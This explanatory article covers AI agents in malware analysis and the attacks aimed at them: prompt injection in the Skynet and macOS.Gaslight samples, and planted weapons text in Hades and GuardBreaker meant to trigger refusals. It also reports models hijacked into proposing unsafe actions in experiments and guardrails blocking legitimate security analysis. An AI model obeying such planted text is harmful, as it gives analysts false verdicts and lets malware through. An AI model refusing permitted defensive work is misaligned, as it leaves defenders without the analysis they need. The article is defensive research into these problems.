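# How AI agents can work with exploits, malware and other attack material without being steered by it

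## Why defenders give attack material to AI agents, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to open files, run commands and search databases. Security teams use agents to sort alerts, analyze malicious programs, test their own networks and write up incidents. For that work, the agents need attack material, meaning exploits, malware samples, attack logs, penetration-testing output and competition write-ups. Giving them this material is risky because an attacker may have written text into it to steer the agent, and because it may trigger safety measures that stop the agent from helping.

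Suppose a company's developers want to install a free software package that a scanner has flagged. An analyst asks an agent whether the package is malicious. The agent lists the files, opens the installation script, looks for code that contacts outside servers, perhaps runs part of the package, and returns a verdict with reasons. Every file it opened came from the package's author, and if the package is malicious, that author wants the agent to judge it safe.

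Analysts risk giving attack material to AI agents mostly because they have too much to read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes manual processes struggling to keep up with the scale of modern networks, and recommends using AI to correlate alerts, logs and forensic traces into one account of an incident. In a statement two months later, the Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, and listed prompt injection among the risks that come with agents' autonomy and tools.

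Older models already saved some work. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues at Google gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, the records of 50 real incidents to summarise. Its unaided summaries left out important details in 35% of comparisons and got facts wrong in 42%. But when analysts edited the model's drafts, reviewers preferred the result to the purely human summary in 77% of comparisons, and preferred the human one in 11%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these error rates are out of date, but defenders still use models because they save effort.

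### What the material is for

An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not allow. A team with a working exploit can check whether its own version of the software has the flaw, confirm that a patch fixes it, and write a rule that detects attempts to exploit it. The Australian guidance on cyber defence includes whether an exploit is available among the factors for deciding which patches to apply first.

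A malware sample is a copy of a harmful program. Responders want to know how it spreads, which files it changes and how to remove it. Antivirus companies publish these details for common malware. The 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that the companies' databases may never include highly customised malware, in which case hands-on analysis may be the only source of details. The package in the analyst's queue could be malware of this kind, written for one target and seen nowhere else.

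Attack logs are the traces an intruder leaves in the records that computers keep of logins, requests and commands. Kramer and colleagues print a paraphrased incident ticket that shows roughly what these logs contain: a spike in network traffic, a login with a weak password, a scheduled job that fetched a file from an outside address, then a scan for other machines to attack. The ticket held the intruder's code and address next to the analysts' comments, so an agent that summarises such a ticket reads both together.

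In a penetration test, an organisation has someone attack its systems to find the weak points before a criminal does. The testing tools probe servers and record the responses, so their output contains text from machines the tester does not control. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found agents that already carry out such tests from end to end. The attacking agents tend to have more autonomy than the defending ones, which often have to wait for a person's approval.

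Security analysts train in capture-the-flag competitions, where players break into deliberately weak systems to recover a hidden string, the flag. Many players then publish a write-up of how they did it. New analysts learn from these write-ups, and experienced ones may use them to recognise a trick in a log. A language model given a write-up also receives a long list of instructions for breaking into a system.

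### One run of text

Before the agent opens the suspect package, the software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, followed by the analyst's question. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what follows, one token at a time. When the predicted tokens form a request to open a file, the software opens it and adds the contents to the same sequence, and the model continues predicting from there.

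Shahriar and colleagues divide this loop into eight stages, from perceiving the task to reflecting on the answer. The package enters at the observation stage, when the agent receives the result of an action. From then on, the analyst's question and the criminal's installation script are part of the same sequence of tokens, as are any labels that mark where the script begins and ends.

This makes prompt injection possible. An injected instruction is text that someone has written into material an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an order or as a fact about its own session. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker owns or supplies the outside content. Defenders mostly face indirect injection, as when an honest analyst gives the agent a malicious package.

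In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a discouraging assessment of whether prompt injection can be fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack that security staff have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website inserts a visitor's input directly into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the input separate from the command, so that the database cannot interpret the input as an instruction.

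David C finds no place inside a language model to put such a wall between instructions and data, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Researchers train models to rank instructions above data, mark the data as data, or try to detect attacks, but all of these methods impose a distinction that the technology does not have. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its designers should assume that it will sometimes be tricked and limit the consequences. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language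 model may be the wrong tool.

David C's argument is based on how the models work and doesn't estimate the size of the danger. Better training might bring the hijack rate, the share of trials in which an agent carries out the injected instruction, close to zero, but the argument would still hold because it says only that safety can't be guaranteed. Official and expert opinion had changed little by the middle of 2026. In June, Ariel Fogel of the software-security foundation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August, the NCSC urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). These measures place limits around the model, as David C's argument implies they should.

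The usual advice fits defenders badly. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and favours a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent examining the suspect package should therefore have only a stranger's access, with no company passwords and no way to change anything that matters. An agent that only reads code can work within those limits, but the rule conflicts with the work of a penetration tester's agent, which needs powerful tools to test at all, and an incident responder's agent, which needs the company's logs. Malware analysts also work with files selected because they are suspect, while a recruiter who uses a model to read CVs can at least hope that most applicants are honest.

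### Three ways to steer an agent

The simplest harm is a wrong verdict, where the agent reports that the package is harmless and the developers install it. The attacker needs no tool access, only influence over the agent's conclusion, and the analyst sees no sign that anything went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate advises defenders to check AI output against the evidence before they act on it. This is sound advice, but an analyst who rechecks every verdict by hand saves little time.

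An attacker can also benefit from keeping the agent from reaching a verdict. Text in the package may lead the agent to treat its session as finished or faulty and stop early. It may also trigger a guardrail, a safety measure in the model's training or in a separate classifier that blocks some requests or answers. Some malware authors try to trigger guardrails on purpose. The harm depends on how the team handles a missing verdict. In triage, the first sorting of samples into harmful, harmless and needing more work, a careful team sends an unanswered case to a person. A pipeline that treats a missing verdict as "nothing found" will wrongly clear harmful samples.

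The most alarming result is an unwanted action, in which the agent uses its own tools for the attacker. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries give the example of an email-monitoring agent that reads a malicious message and downloads malware. The possible damage depends on what the agent is allowed to access. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The six agencies add that a misused agent acts under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection takes longer.

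Security tools are attractive targets because they have access to so much information and people act on their answers. The directorate's guidance on cyber defence states that "AI used for defence is itself a target" and recommends safeguards against prompt injection whenever an AI system takes in logs and artefacts.

### Obeying the material and refusing to work on it

Attack material is dual use, meaning it can be used for both attack and defence. An analyst can test a patch with the same exploit that an attacker uses to break into a company that has not installed it. A model has little to distinguish the two from the text of a request alone, so guardrails that stop attackers will sometimes also block legitimate requests, which is called false refusal.

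Gullibility and overcaution are separate failures, not opposite ends of one scale, so one agent can have both.

| | The agent works on the material | The agent refuses to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It does not follow injected instructions** | The analyst gets a verdict based on the code | False refusal: the agent does no damage, and the analyst does the work by hand |
| **It follows injected instructions** | Hijack: a wrong verdict or an unwanted action | The attacker gets the silence they wanted, or the agent acts for the attacker and still refuses the analyst |

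The combination in the bottom right cell is possible because a guardrail responds to dangerous subject matter, such as a working exploit, while an injected instruction may ask for something that looks like routine housekeeping. Refusals are also less dependable than they seem. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents perform offensive tasks that the underlying model often refuses when asked directly.

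A measure meant to fix one failure can make the other worse. Making a model more cautious about anything that resembles an attack will probably lower the hijack rate, but it will also make the model more cautious about malware reports, exploit code and capture-the-flag write-ups, which resemble attacks because they describe them. A filter that looks for injected instructions will likewise raise false alarms on documents full of commands. Loosening the guardrails so that analysts get their answers makes hijacking easier, because an agent that runs attack tools without objection has one less safeguard when the request to run them comes from the package.

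The size of this trade-off surely differs between models. The trade-off also makes a hijack rate alone a poor measure of an agent's usefulness, since an agent that refused every package would have a hijack rate of zero.

Some measures mostly avoid the trade-off. Removing network access limits what a hijacked agent can do without making it more likely to refuse. Quarantine designs go further by preventing the model that reads untrusted text from choosing the actions. A provider can also verify its users' identities and loosen the guardrails only for professionals. This helps with refusals but doesn't address hijacking, because the injected instruction comes from the file rather than the verified user.

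### How analysts handled dangerous files before AI

Malware analysts had their own precautions long before language models, and most of these guard against a single event, the file running.

The basic safeguard is isolation. NIST describes a sandbox as a controlled environment that restricts what a program can do and separates it from everything else on the computer. A virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, gives stronger separation. An infection stays inside it unless the virtualisation software itself is involved, and restarting from a clean copy removes the infection. Isolation stops or at least confines code, but it does not stop text, because the findings have to leave the sandbox. An agent working inside the sandbox can do less damage if it takes an unwanted action, but the attack material can mislead the agent into a wrong verdict as easily there as anywhere else.

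Analysts also take smaller precautions against running malware by accident. Stevens (2016), in *Handling Malware Samples*, adds an extra extension to each sample's name, so that a stray double-click on a Windows machine launches nothing, and stores each sample in its own password-protected archive. Zeltser, in *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers*, says the archive gets the sample past antivirus scanners on its way to a colleague and makes accidental infection harder. Renaming a file leaves its contents readable, and the archive hides them only while it stays locked. Stevens wrote tools that read a sample directly from the archive without saving it to disk, which keeps the code from running but still gives the reader the full text.

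Web addresses get similar treatment. Following a live link to an attacker's server can expose the analyst's location and employer, deliver malware, or alert the attacker to the investigation, and some mail systems fetch links without anyone clicking. Analysts therefore "defang" addresses, for example by putting square brackets around the dots, so that software no longer recognises a link. *Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2026), a draft specification and not an internet standard, describes one consistent, reversible way to do this. Its stated aim is to prevent automatic activation, not to hide anything from human readers. A model can also read a defanged address and any text next to it.

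Antivirus quarantine comes closest to keeping a file's text away from an agent. NIST describes it as storing infected files in isolation for later disinfection or examination. The degree of isolation depends on the product. WatchGuard's *Manage Quarantined Files* describes an encrypted folder that no other process can access, so a file in it can't run and an agent can't read it. That protection ends when someone takes the file out so the agent can work out what it does.

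## Malware that talks to the AI analyst: Skynet and macOS.Gaslight

Analysts reverse engineer a suspect file to work out what it does, usually without its source code. This work is slow, and AI agents now do some of it. Since 2025, at least two malware authors have put text into their programs for such agents to read.

### How an AI analyst reaches a verdict

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* described a prototype agent that classifies a file as malicious or benign without being told its origin or purpose. Conventional tools first identify the file type, its structure and the parts that need closer analysis. The analysis programs angr and Ghidra then reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which.

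The language model works through this map function by function, calling further tools as needed. These include sandboxes for analysing a program's memory, a search of technical documentation, and decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code. The model's summary of each important function goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that a human reviewer can use to trace how the agent reached its conclusion.

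Checking the conclusion is harder, because no program can compute whether a file is malicious. Code that resists reverse engineering, for example, doesn't settle the question either way. Ire can call a validator, which compares the claims in Ire's report with the chain of evidence and draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers. In one test, Ire correctly identified a program for shutting down antivirus software as malicious but mistook one of its functions for a defence against debugging, and the validator marked that claim as unsupported. A validator like this can catch claims that go beyond the evidence, but it is less clear that it protects against false evidence, since much of the evidence comes from the file.

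For each of two tests, Microsoft reports precision (the share of flagged files that were malicious), recall (the share of malicious files that the agent flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless files that it flagged). On a public collection of Windows drivers, precision was 0.98, recall 0.83 and the false-positive rate 2%. The other test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for a human expert. Precision there was 0.89 and the false-positive rate 4%, but recall was only 0.26. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* incorrectly reported the precision as recall, stating that the agent had flagged nearly nine in ten of the malicious files.

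The figures for the harder test imply that a little over half of the files were malicious, perhaps 2,200 of them. Ire would have caught about 580 of these, missed about 1,600, and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files. A flag was therefore worth acting on, but an unflagged file was about as likely to be malicious as harmless. If an attacker had persuaded the agent not to flag a file, nobody would have noticed one more miss among so many.

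These results are from 2025. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a mid-2026 case involving a variant of a known Windows backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access. On 28 May, only one of 72 antivirus products flagged it on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many scanners. Ire classified it as malicious after a single run and described in detail how it works.

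The file contained text that could have misled a careless reader. One function had a name suggesting that it dealt with a network driver, but its code only made the program start at each login. In its report, Ire called the name suspicious and did not claim that the program intercepted traffic. The file also contained the name of a hacking group in plain text. Microsoft points out that the name could be a leftover, a trophy or a deliberate plant, and that such a string can bias a model's verdict. Ire did not attribute the file to anyone. Microsoft chose to publish this one favourable case, so it doesn't show how often suggestive text misleads the agent.

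Malware authors have good reason to try to steer AI analysts, which sometimes catch what other scanners miss. VirusTotal (2025) reported that its AI tool, Code Insight, had recognised a malicious Mac program when no antivirus engine flagged it. The program downloads further malware and steals data, and a human reverse engineer later confirmed every detail of the tool's description.

### Skynet

The first publicly documented attempt to talk an AI analyst out of a verdict was crude. It came in a Windows program, apparently named Skynet by its author, that someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025, according to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025). The program checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, tried to read files such as the user's private key for remote logins, and set up a connection through the anonymity network Tor. But it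 printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, and prepared resources it never used. Check Point Research took it for an experiment or a component of something unfinished.

One of its strings was written for a language model to read. Strings are pieces of text stored inside a program, such as error messages or web addresses, and analysts routinely extract them because they show what the program is for. This one told the model to drop its existing instructions, take on a different task and report that it had found no malware.

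Check Point Research first made sure that its model had no access to anything it could damage, then had OpenAI's o3 examine the code, and repeated the test with GPT-4.1. Both models ignored the injected instruction and continued the analysis. This was a small test of two models that are now old, and Check Point Research claims only that the attempt fails against "some LLMs". It thinks the text was probably far from working, and it could only guess whether the malware's author had a practical purpose or was just curious.

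The attempt could have succeeded only if the model had followed the malware author's instruction over the analyst's and then put a false statement in its report. The instruction was also easy to notice, since ordinary software has no reason to tell an AI analyst what to conclude. Check Point Research still expected more and better attempts. Malware authors had found hundreds of ways to detect or escape sandboxes after analysts began using them, and Check Point saw no reason they wouldn't target AI analysts too.

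### macOS.Gaslight

A year later, on 23 June 2026, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report on a much more serious program. The program is an implant, meaning malware that stays on a computer and takes orders from an operator. It runs on Macs and receives its orders through the messaging service Telegram. It can give the operator a command line on the victim's machine, and it contains a script that collects browser data, command histories and a copy of the file in which macOS keeps passwords.

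Someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal on 22 May, and it drew attention in early June, when Apple added a rule for it to the malware protection built into macOS. The rule recognises only that exact file, so a slightly altered copy would escape it. SentinelOne has "high confidence" that the implant belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, because the file and a sibling file each match a different family of Apple detection rules that SentinelOne associates with earlier North Korean malware.

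Gaslight contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of text with 38 fabricated "system" messages. The author formatted the block so that a language model might mistake the messages for notices from the analyst's own software. Many describe technical trouble in the session, and others warn of security problems. SentinelOne concludes that the author wanted the agent to abandon its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. Other malware authors have made provoking such refusals their main tactic.

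Skynet's author tried to replace the agent's task, whereas Gaslight's author instead supplied false information about the conditions the agent was working under. This may be harder to resist, because an agent that ignores every order it finds in a file can still believe a false report that its session has broken down, and stopping is often the right response to a real breakdown. The attacker also needs less from the agent, since it may be enough for the agent to stop without giving a verdict.

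Real sessions fail often enough to make such messages plausible. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes the company's system for analysing Mac malware, in which agents using four different reverse-engineering tools check one another's claims. During one early run, a timeout at the model provider silently killed an agent, and the coordinating agent replaced it after the staff pointed out that the final report had not arrived. The scripts that ran the analysis tools also reported that an analysis was complete even if the tool had crashed, and the agents then produced nonsensical findings from empty files.

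SentinelOne's engineers fixed the scripts by making them stop with an error whenever a tool reported failure. The same principle should help against Gaslight. Ordinary software outside the model can track whether the session is working, so nobody has to rely on the model's impression of it. The software can also restart or escalate any analysis that ends without a verdict, so an agent that stops early only delays the defenders. This wouldn't help if the agent finished its report but left out half the evidence.

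### Does it work?

SentinelOne did not show that Gaslight's messages have ever stopped an agent. The operator supplies settings when the implant runs, and the sample did not include them, so the researchers examined the file without running it. They reasonably inferred the messages' purpose from their content and format, but they report no test on any model. Nobody appears to have published a success rate against a real triage system.

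SentinelOne's report doesn't support two claims in OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry states that the malware causes triage agents to misinterpret or abort their analysis. It also classes the case as an incident, rather than only a risk, because an AI system's malfunction contributed to harm.

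The file's low detection rate doesn't prove anything about the messages either. No conventional engine on VirusTotal flagged the file when SentinelOne published its report, but 29 vendors did a week later, according to Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* (2026). The fake system messages are aimed at language models, so they are unlikely to explain why engines that match files against known patterns missed it.

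Experiments on other files suggest that the success rate would vary widely between systems. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites both Skynet and Gaslight as motivation but uses harmless programs built for the purpose. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each analysed 20 of these programs. When the software mixed text from the program freely with the rest of the prompt, in 35 of 40 cases the models proposed an unsafe action that the text had suggested. They never proposed it for the clean versions. Marking the program's text as data reduced the number of unsafe proposals from 35 to 15.

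Santos-Grueiro then gave the same two models 16 new programs and the output of real reverse-engineering tools. The planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. The attack had worked on these models 88% of the time in the earlier setup. The programs, the task and the presentation had all changed, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Given how much the results varied, it would be rash to guess Gaslight's success rate from its design.

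In *MARS*, Choi (2026) inserted instruction-like text into the evidence from malicious files and found no clear overall change in the share of these files that three models flagged. However, when Gemini 2.5 Flash listed a file's suspicious behaviours for a separate formula to score, 28 of the 44 malicious files that had raised an alert no longer did once the text was inserted. Some of this drop is probably ordinary inconsistency, since the same setup gave varying alerts for 13 of 59 unchanged files across ten runs.

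Some evidence suggests that false information works better than orders. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that plain orders changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 malware verdicts, while a false but plausible account of the file changed 30. That makes the shift from Skynet to Gaslight look sensible for an attacker, although Gaslight's false story is about the session rather than the file and may work very differently.

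A deployed agent may also have evidence that text in the file can't alter so easily. The malware agent from the security company CrowdStrike runs the file in a sandbox, looks for similar samples in a large collection and checks the file against more than 5,000 detection rules. Fake messages don't change what a program does in a sandbox, but they could still affect the agent when it combines these results into a final report.

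Text written for AI analysts can help defenders detect malware. SentinelOne's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* summarises a later study of an open-source tool for defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering. The tool slowed the analysis but didn't stop it, and defenders could use its traps as detection signatures. Gaslight's block might also work as a signature, since very few legitimate programs would contain dozens of fake system messages in a format meant for AI triage.

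### The price of keeping hostile text out

SentinelOne advises anyone building triage tools to treat the contents of samples as adversarial input and never as instructions, and to "be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely". Builders can't guarantee that a model will treat text only as data, for the reasons that David C of the NCSC gave, and the 15 unsafe proposals that remained in Santos-Grueiro's experiment support this. Keeping the text out of the model would prevent the text from steering it, but analysts get a lot of their information from that text.

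SentinelOne's report on Gaslight shows how much an analyst can learn from the strings in a program. The implant stores the names of its 15 settings in plain text, and several refer to Linux and GitHub, which suggested to the researchers that the Mac program belongs to a larger set of tools. Other strings list the commands available to the operator, and another contains the label the implant uses to pose as an Apple service. An agent without these strings would have had to work out the same things from the code, which might not have been possible.

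The company's triage system runs counter to the advice. Its scripts extract every string, imported function and cross-reference, so the data is available whether or not a model requests it. This helped in a test on a known piece of malware called SysJoker, where one tool had garbled part of the attacker's server address and the agents corrected it by comparing the same string in another tool's output.

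Choi offers a rough measure of how much withholding text reduces detection. Removing a set of fields that fixed detection rules rely on as warning signs reduced recall by 10.0 percentage points when the models gave a verdict directly, and by 29.2 points when they listed behaviours for the formula to score. The models still had the rest of the evidence, so withholding all the text could reduce recall further.

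For deciding only whether a file is malicious, though, the text may matter less than one would expect. Choi also trained a conventional classifier on five facts about each file: the type of processor it runs on, its size, how random its bytes look, whether its author had packed it (compressed or encrypted it, often to hide the contents), and whether it carries a digital signature. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on malicious and harmless files, was 93.6% for Windows programs and 88.8% for Linux programs. The six language models that read the full evidence averaged 92.4% and 90.9%. The comparison favors the classifier, because Choi trained it on files from the same collection, where malicious and harmless programs tended to run on different types of processor. It would probably do worse on files that arrive at a real company.

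Identifying a file's malware family depends much more on text. In Choi's tests, a simple statistical model identified the family of 42% of the malicious Windows files and 45% of the Linux ones without the text, and 61% and 83% with the full text. An analyst who withheld all text from the agent might still get a usable alarm, but would lose much of what a responder needs to find and remove the rest of the infection.

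Quarantine designs, which separate reading from acting, are one way to keep the text and limit the damage. Removing only the hostile text would lose less than removing all of it. But a filter would have to recognise the hostile text, and Gaslight's author took care to make it look like the analyst's own software.

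## Malware written to make AI scanners refuse

Gaslight's fake system messages mostly depend on an agent believing them. In the summer of 2026, other malware authors tried to trigger AI scanners' guardrails instead. They put text about nuclear and biological weapons into their programs, apparently so that a scanner would refuse to continue and never report the malicious code. This can work even if the model doesn't obey the attacker or believe a false story, because the refusal alone leaves the analyst without a verdict.

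### Hades

Developers build much of their software from free packages downloaded from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A family of malware called Shai-Hulud has been spreading through these registries since September 2025. The first versions were worms that republished all of a victim's packages with the malware inside. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* links the earlier waves "with high confidence" to a group called TeamPCP. On 12 May 2026 the group released the worm's complete source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and reportedly offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it. Similar code is therefore no longer good evidence that two attacks came from the same group, and it is uncertain who made the later waves.

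One of these was Hades, named after Greek-mythology markers in the online repositories that receive its stolen data, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. The security company Socket found 37 malicious PyPI files in early June and reported 23 more in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*. Some were malicious versions of real packages for bioinformatics research. Others had names that a developer might type by mistake or confuse with a popular tool. The malware searches developers' machines and build servers for credentials, including package-publishing tokens, any one of which can let the attackers publish more malicious packages.

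The main malicious file in these packages begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text on subjects that models tend to refuse to discuss. The computer skips comments when it runs a program, so Socket concludes that the attacker wrote this one for AI scanners and analysts' assistants. Socket says the text might make a model refuse, confuse it, or lead it to classify the file before it reaches the malware.

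Zscaler, relying on an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, instead reports that the text contains instructions for the model to declare the package clean. Zscaler lists a safety refusal as another way the same kind of scanner could fail. The two accounts may describe different samples, or different parts of one long text.

In Socket's report, the company's own AI scanner correctly flagged one of the new packages. That package did not include the file with the comment, so the result doesn't show that the scanner can withstand the forbidden text.

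### Copies of the idea

Planting text takes an attacker almost no effort, and others can copy it without understanding the rest of the malware. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces one early example, a two-line comment in a remote-control script called FRUITSHELL that told AI models the script was harmless. Over the following 15 months, Cisco's security research group Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts by at least four different actors.

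Some AI providers give developers a test string that makes a model refuse, so they can check how their software handles refusals. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reports finding one provider's string in the account and repository of someone who had copied the leaked Shai-Hulud code and begun to extend it. OX Security could not tell whether this person belonged to TeamPCP. Dataminr, a threat-monitoring company, attributes the use of such strings to TeamPCP itself, but OX Security's findings don't establish that the original code contained one. Defenders can use the string as intended, to check whether their own scanner lets a file through when the model refuses to analyze it.

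### GuardBreaker

In late August 2026, the security company ESET described a similar trick, which it named GuardBreaker, in an attack on a target in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a group that ESET considers aligned with Russia, had added a comment to a script it used early in the attack. The comment was a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon. The script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings more malware onto the machine.

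The group usually targets transport and energy companies. It has previously broken into networks and given Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, access to the useful ones (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already warned in July of a fake text-editor plug-in that installed a new version of the group's MATCHBOIL tool (The Hacker News, 2026, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis*).

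ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 thought the target's defences might include an AI system. This fits with the group's recent malware, which also checked whether common analysis tools were running. But a comment is so easy to add that the group may have included it without knowing anything about the target's scanners. GuardBreaker is good evidence that the attackers wanted to stop AI scanners, but ESET does not report that the comment stopped any, so the evidence that it worked is weak.

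### How a refusal becomes a pass

A guardrail can be a classifier separate from the model, which checks the text going in and coming out and can stop an answer at any point. JFrog, a company that makes tools for managing software packages, saw refusals when it examined a Shai-Hulud file, and Cohen (2026) attributes them to this kind of guardrail in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. When such a classifier detects a forbidden subject, it discards the answer and returns a refusal without giving the model a chance to reconsider, even if the model has already written half of a correct analysis.

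Suppose a company's pipeline sends every new package to a model, asks for a list of suspicious findings, and blocks any package that has at least one. If the model refuses to examine a package, it returns an apology and no findings. Unless the programmer planned for refusals, the pipeline treats the lack of findings as a clean result and installs the package, even though neither the model nor a person has judged it safe.

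A refusal can therefore be safe in a chat but dangerous in an automated pipeline. A person who asks a chatbot about a file and gets a refusal knows that the chatbot hasn't answered the question, but a pipeline detects a refusal only if its programmer told it to look for one.

### One file in several set-ups

JFrog tested this by giving the same Shai-Hulud file to several models through chatbots, an API, the coding agent Claude Code, and a program for running models on one's own computer. The file opened with text made to look like classified documents about weapons, followed by the disguised malware.

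| Set-up | Result in JFrog's test |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every mode tested | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini through the API | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Found the malware and the planted text |

Cohen argues that the results depended on whether a guardrail could block the analysis rather than on the model's ability. The two Gemini results support this but don't prove it. The same model found the malware through one channel and returned nothing through the other, but a provider's chatbot and API can also differ in other ways, such as the instructions the provider adds. The blocked answers are better evidence. Cohen watched them form and saw the model point out the suspicious code, the disguise and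 even the planted text before the guardrail replaced everything with a refusal.

This makes a model's skill at reading code partly irrelevant to an attacker. It also means that a good score on a malware benchmark is weak evidence of how well a scanner will work if the benchmark ran through a different channel, so a team choosing a scanner has to test the exact set-up it will use.

The test used one file at one moment in June 2026, and Cohen reports no repeated trials, so it can't distinguish a set-up that always blocks such files from one that blocks them half the time. Cohen expects the results to change as providers adjust their guardrails. The result also doesn't show that Claude refuses whenever a file mentions weapons. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, published two months earlier, also tested planted text on forbidden subjects, which had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6.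 In all seven tests of text that played no part in the program, the model recognised the text as dead code or prompt injection. The text, files and set-ups differed from JFrog's, so the two results are compatible.

The same experiments suggest that an analyst's wording can matter as much as the attacker's. On one piece of code that contained no malware, Opus 4.6 refused none of five requests with ordinary wording, but all five when the request described the task as security work. Five runs is a small sample, but a change from none to all is unlikely to be due to chance.

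Fetterman reports that Talos collected 84 samples from four families of malware containing text aimed at AI analysts, and found that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The figure covers attempts to influence AI analysis in general, so it isn't a refusal rate. It suggests that planted text is unreliable but works too often for defenders to ignore, particularly when a single missed package can expose a company's credentials.

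### Handling a refused file

The most important remedy, which requires no progress in AI, is to stop treating a refusal as a pass. Cohen advises teams to count it as a null result and send the file to another kind of check or to a person. Zscaler recommends the same for any missing verdict, and ESET adds that no single language model should have sole authority to declare code safe. A pipeline should release a file only when an analysis of the whole file has returned an explicit verdict.

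Requiring a complete analysis matters because a scanner can fail to produce a result for reasons other than refusal. ESET mentions an npm package whose main file contained a huge amount of repetitive text, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) before it reached the malicious part. A pipeline that looks only for refusal wording would miss a scan that ended early for this reason.

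If every refused file went to a person, attackers could fill the queue with files that make scanners refuse. ESET warns that attackers might deliberately push cases into human review to cause delay. It therefore makes sense to run automatic checks first and have people review only the files that remain unclear. A second model could be one of these checks. In JFrog's test, a model on a local computer finished the analysis that others had blocked, although a different file might have produced the opposite result.

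Detection without AI works well against these files. Forbidden text in a comment doesn't hide the code below it, and Socket says the trick is "not a magical bypass against static detection", which examines a file without running it. Rules that search for known patterns still work, as do programs that remove the disguise from code or watch what it does. Cohen lists several warning signs in JFrog's file that can be found without a model. For example, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it started a program during installation.

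The Hades packages were detectable even earlier. The attackers uploaded six of them with a JavaScript tool that publishers of Python packages don't normally use. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* calls this an immediate red flag and reports that the company quarantined all six within 30 minutes. Zscaler recommends that companies wait a set period before using any newly released package. Even a one-day wait would have protected a company from these six, regardless of how its AI scanner responded to them.

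Juraj Janosik, who leads AI work at ESET, told Markovic that such layers may be cheaper and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with complex models. ESET sells layered security products, so this is also a sales argument, but the Hades case supports it. His argument is less convincing for new, well-disguised malware. Teams use models because fixed rules miss some of those files, and if the model refuses to analyze one, the team could lose the only check likely to catch it.

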